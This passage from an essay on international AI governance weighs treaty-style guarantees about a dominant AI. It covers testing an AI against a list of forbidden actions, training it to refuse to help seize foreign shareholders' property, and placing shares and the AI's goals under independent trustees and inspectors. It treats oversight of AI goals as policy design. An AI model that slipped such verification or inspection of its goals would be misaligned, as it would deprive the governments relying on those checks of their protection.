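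Even that limited guarantee could be hard to write. A government would want to know whether it covered cyberattacks, propaganda, economic pressure or help for a domestic opposition. Some people under repressive governments would object to an AI that protected their rulers. Still, negotiators could discuss a list of forbidden actions, and engineers could test an AI against it. It would be much harder to test whether an AI had correctly worked out what a wiser humanity would want.

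The two promises could also support each other. Developers could train the AI to refuse to help seize foreign shareholders' property or hide profits from them. The winner then couldn't use its most powerful tool to avoid paying. Shares transferred now would give foreign governments something of value while researchers look for better ways to verify an AI's goals, and part of the dividends could pay for that research.

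Promises to share money and to share the AI's goals are less reassuring together if the same people control both. Suppose a rival thinks each promise has a 50% chance of holding. If the promises depend on different people and fail independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one will hold. If one government can both retrain the AI and cancel the shares, the promises may hold or fail together, in which case the chance is still only 50%. To get the full benefit of combining them, the parties would need a trustee outside the winner's country to hold the shares and foreign inspectors with the power to block changes to the AI's goals.
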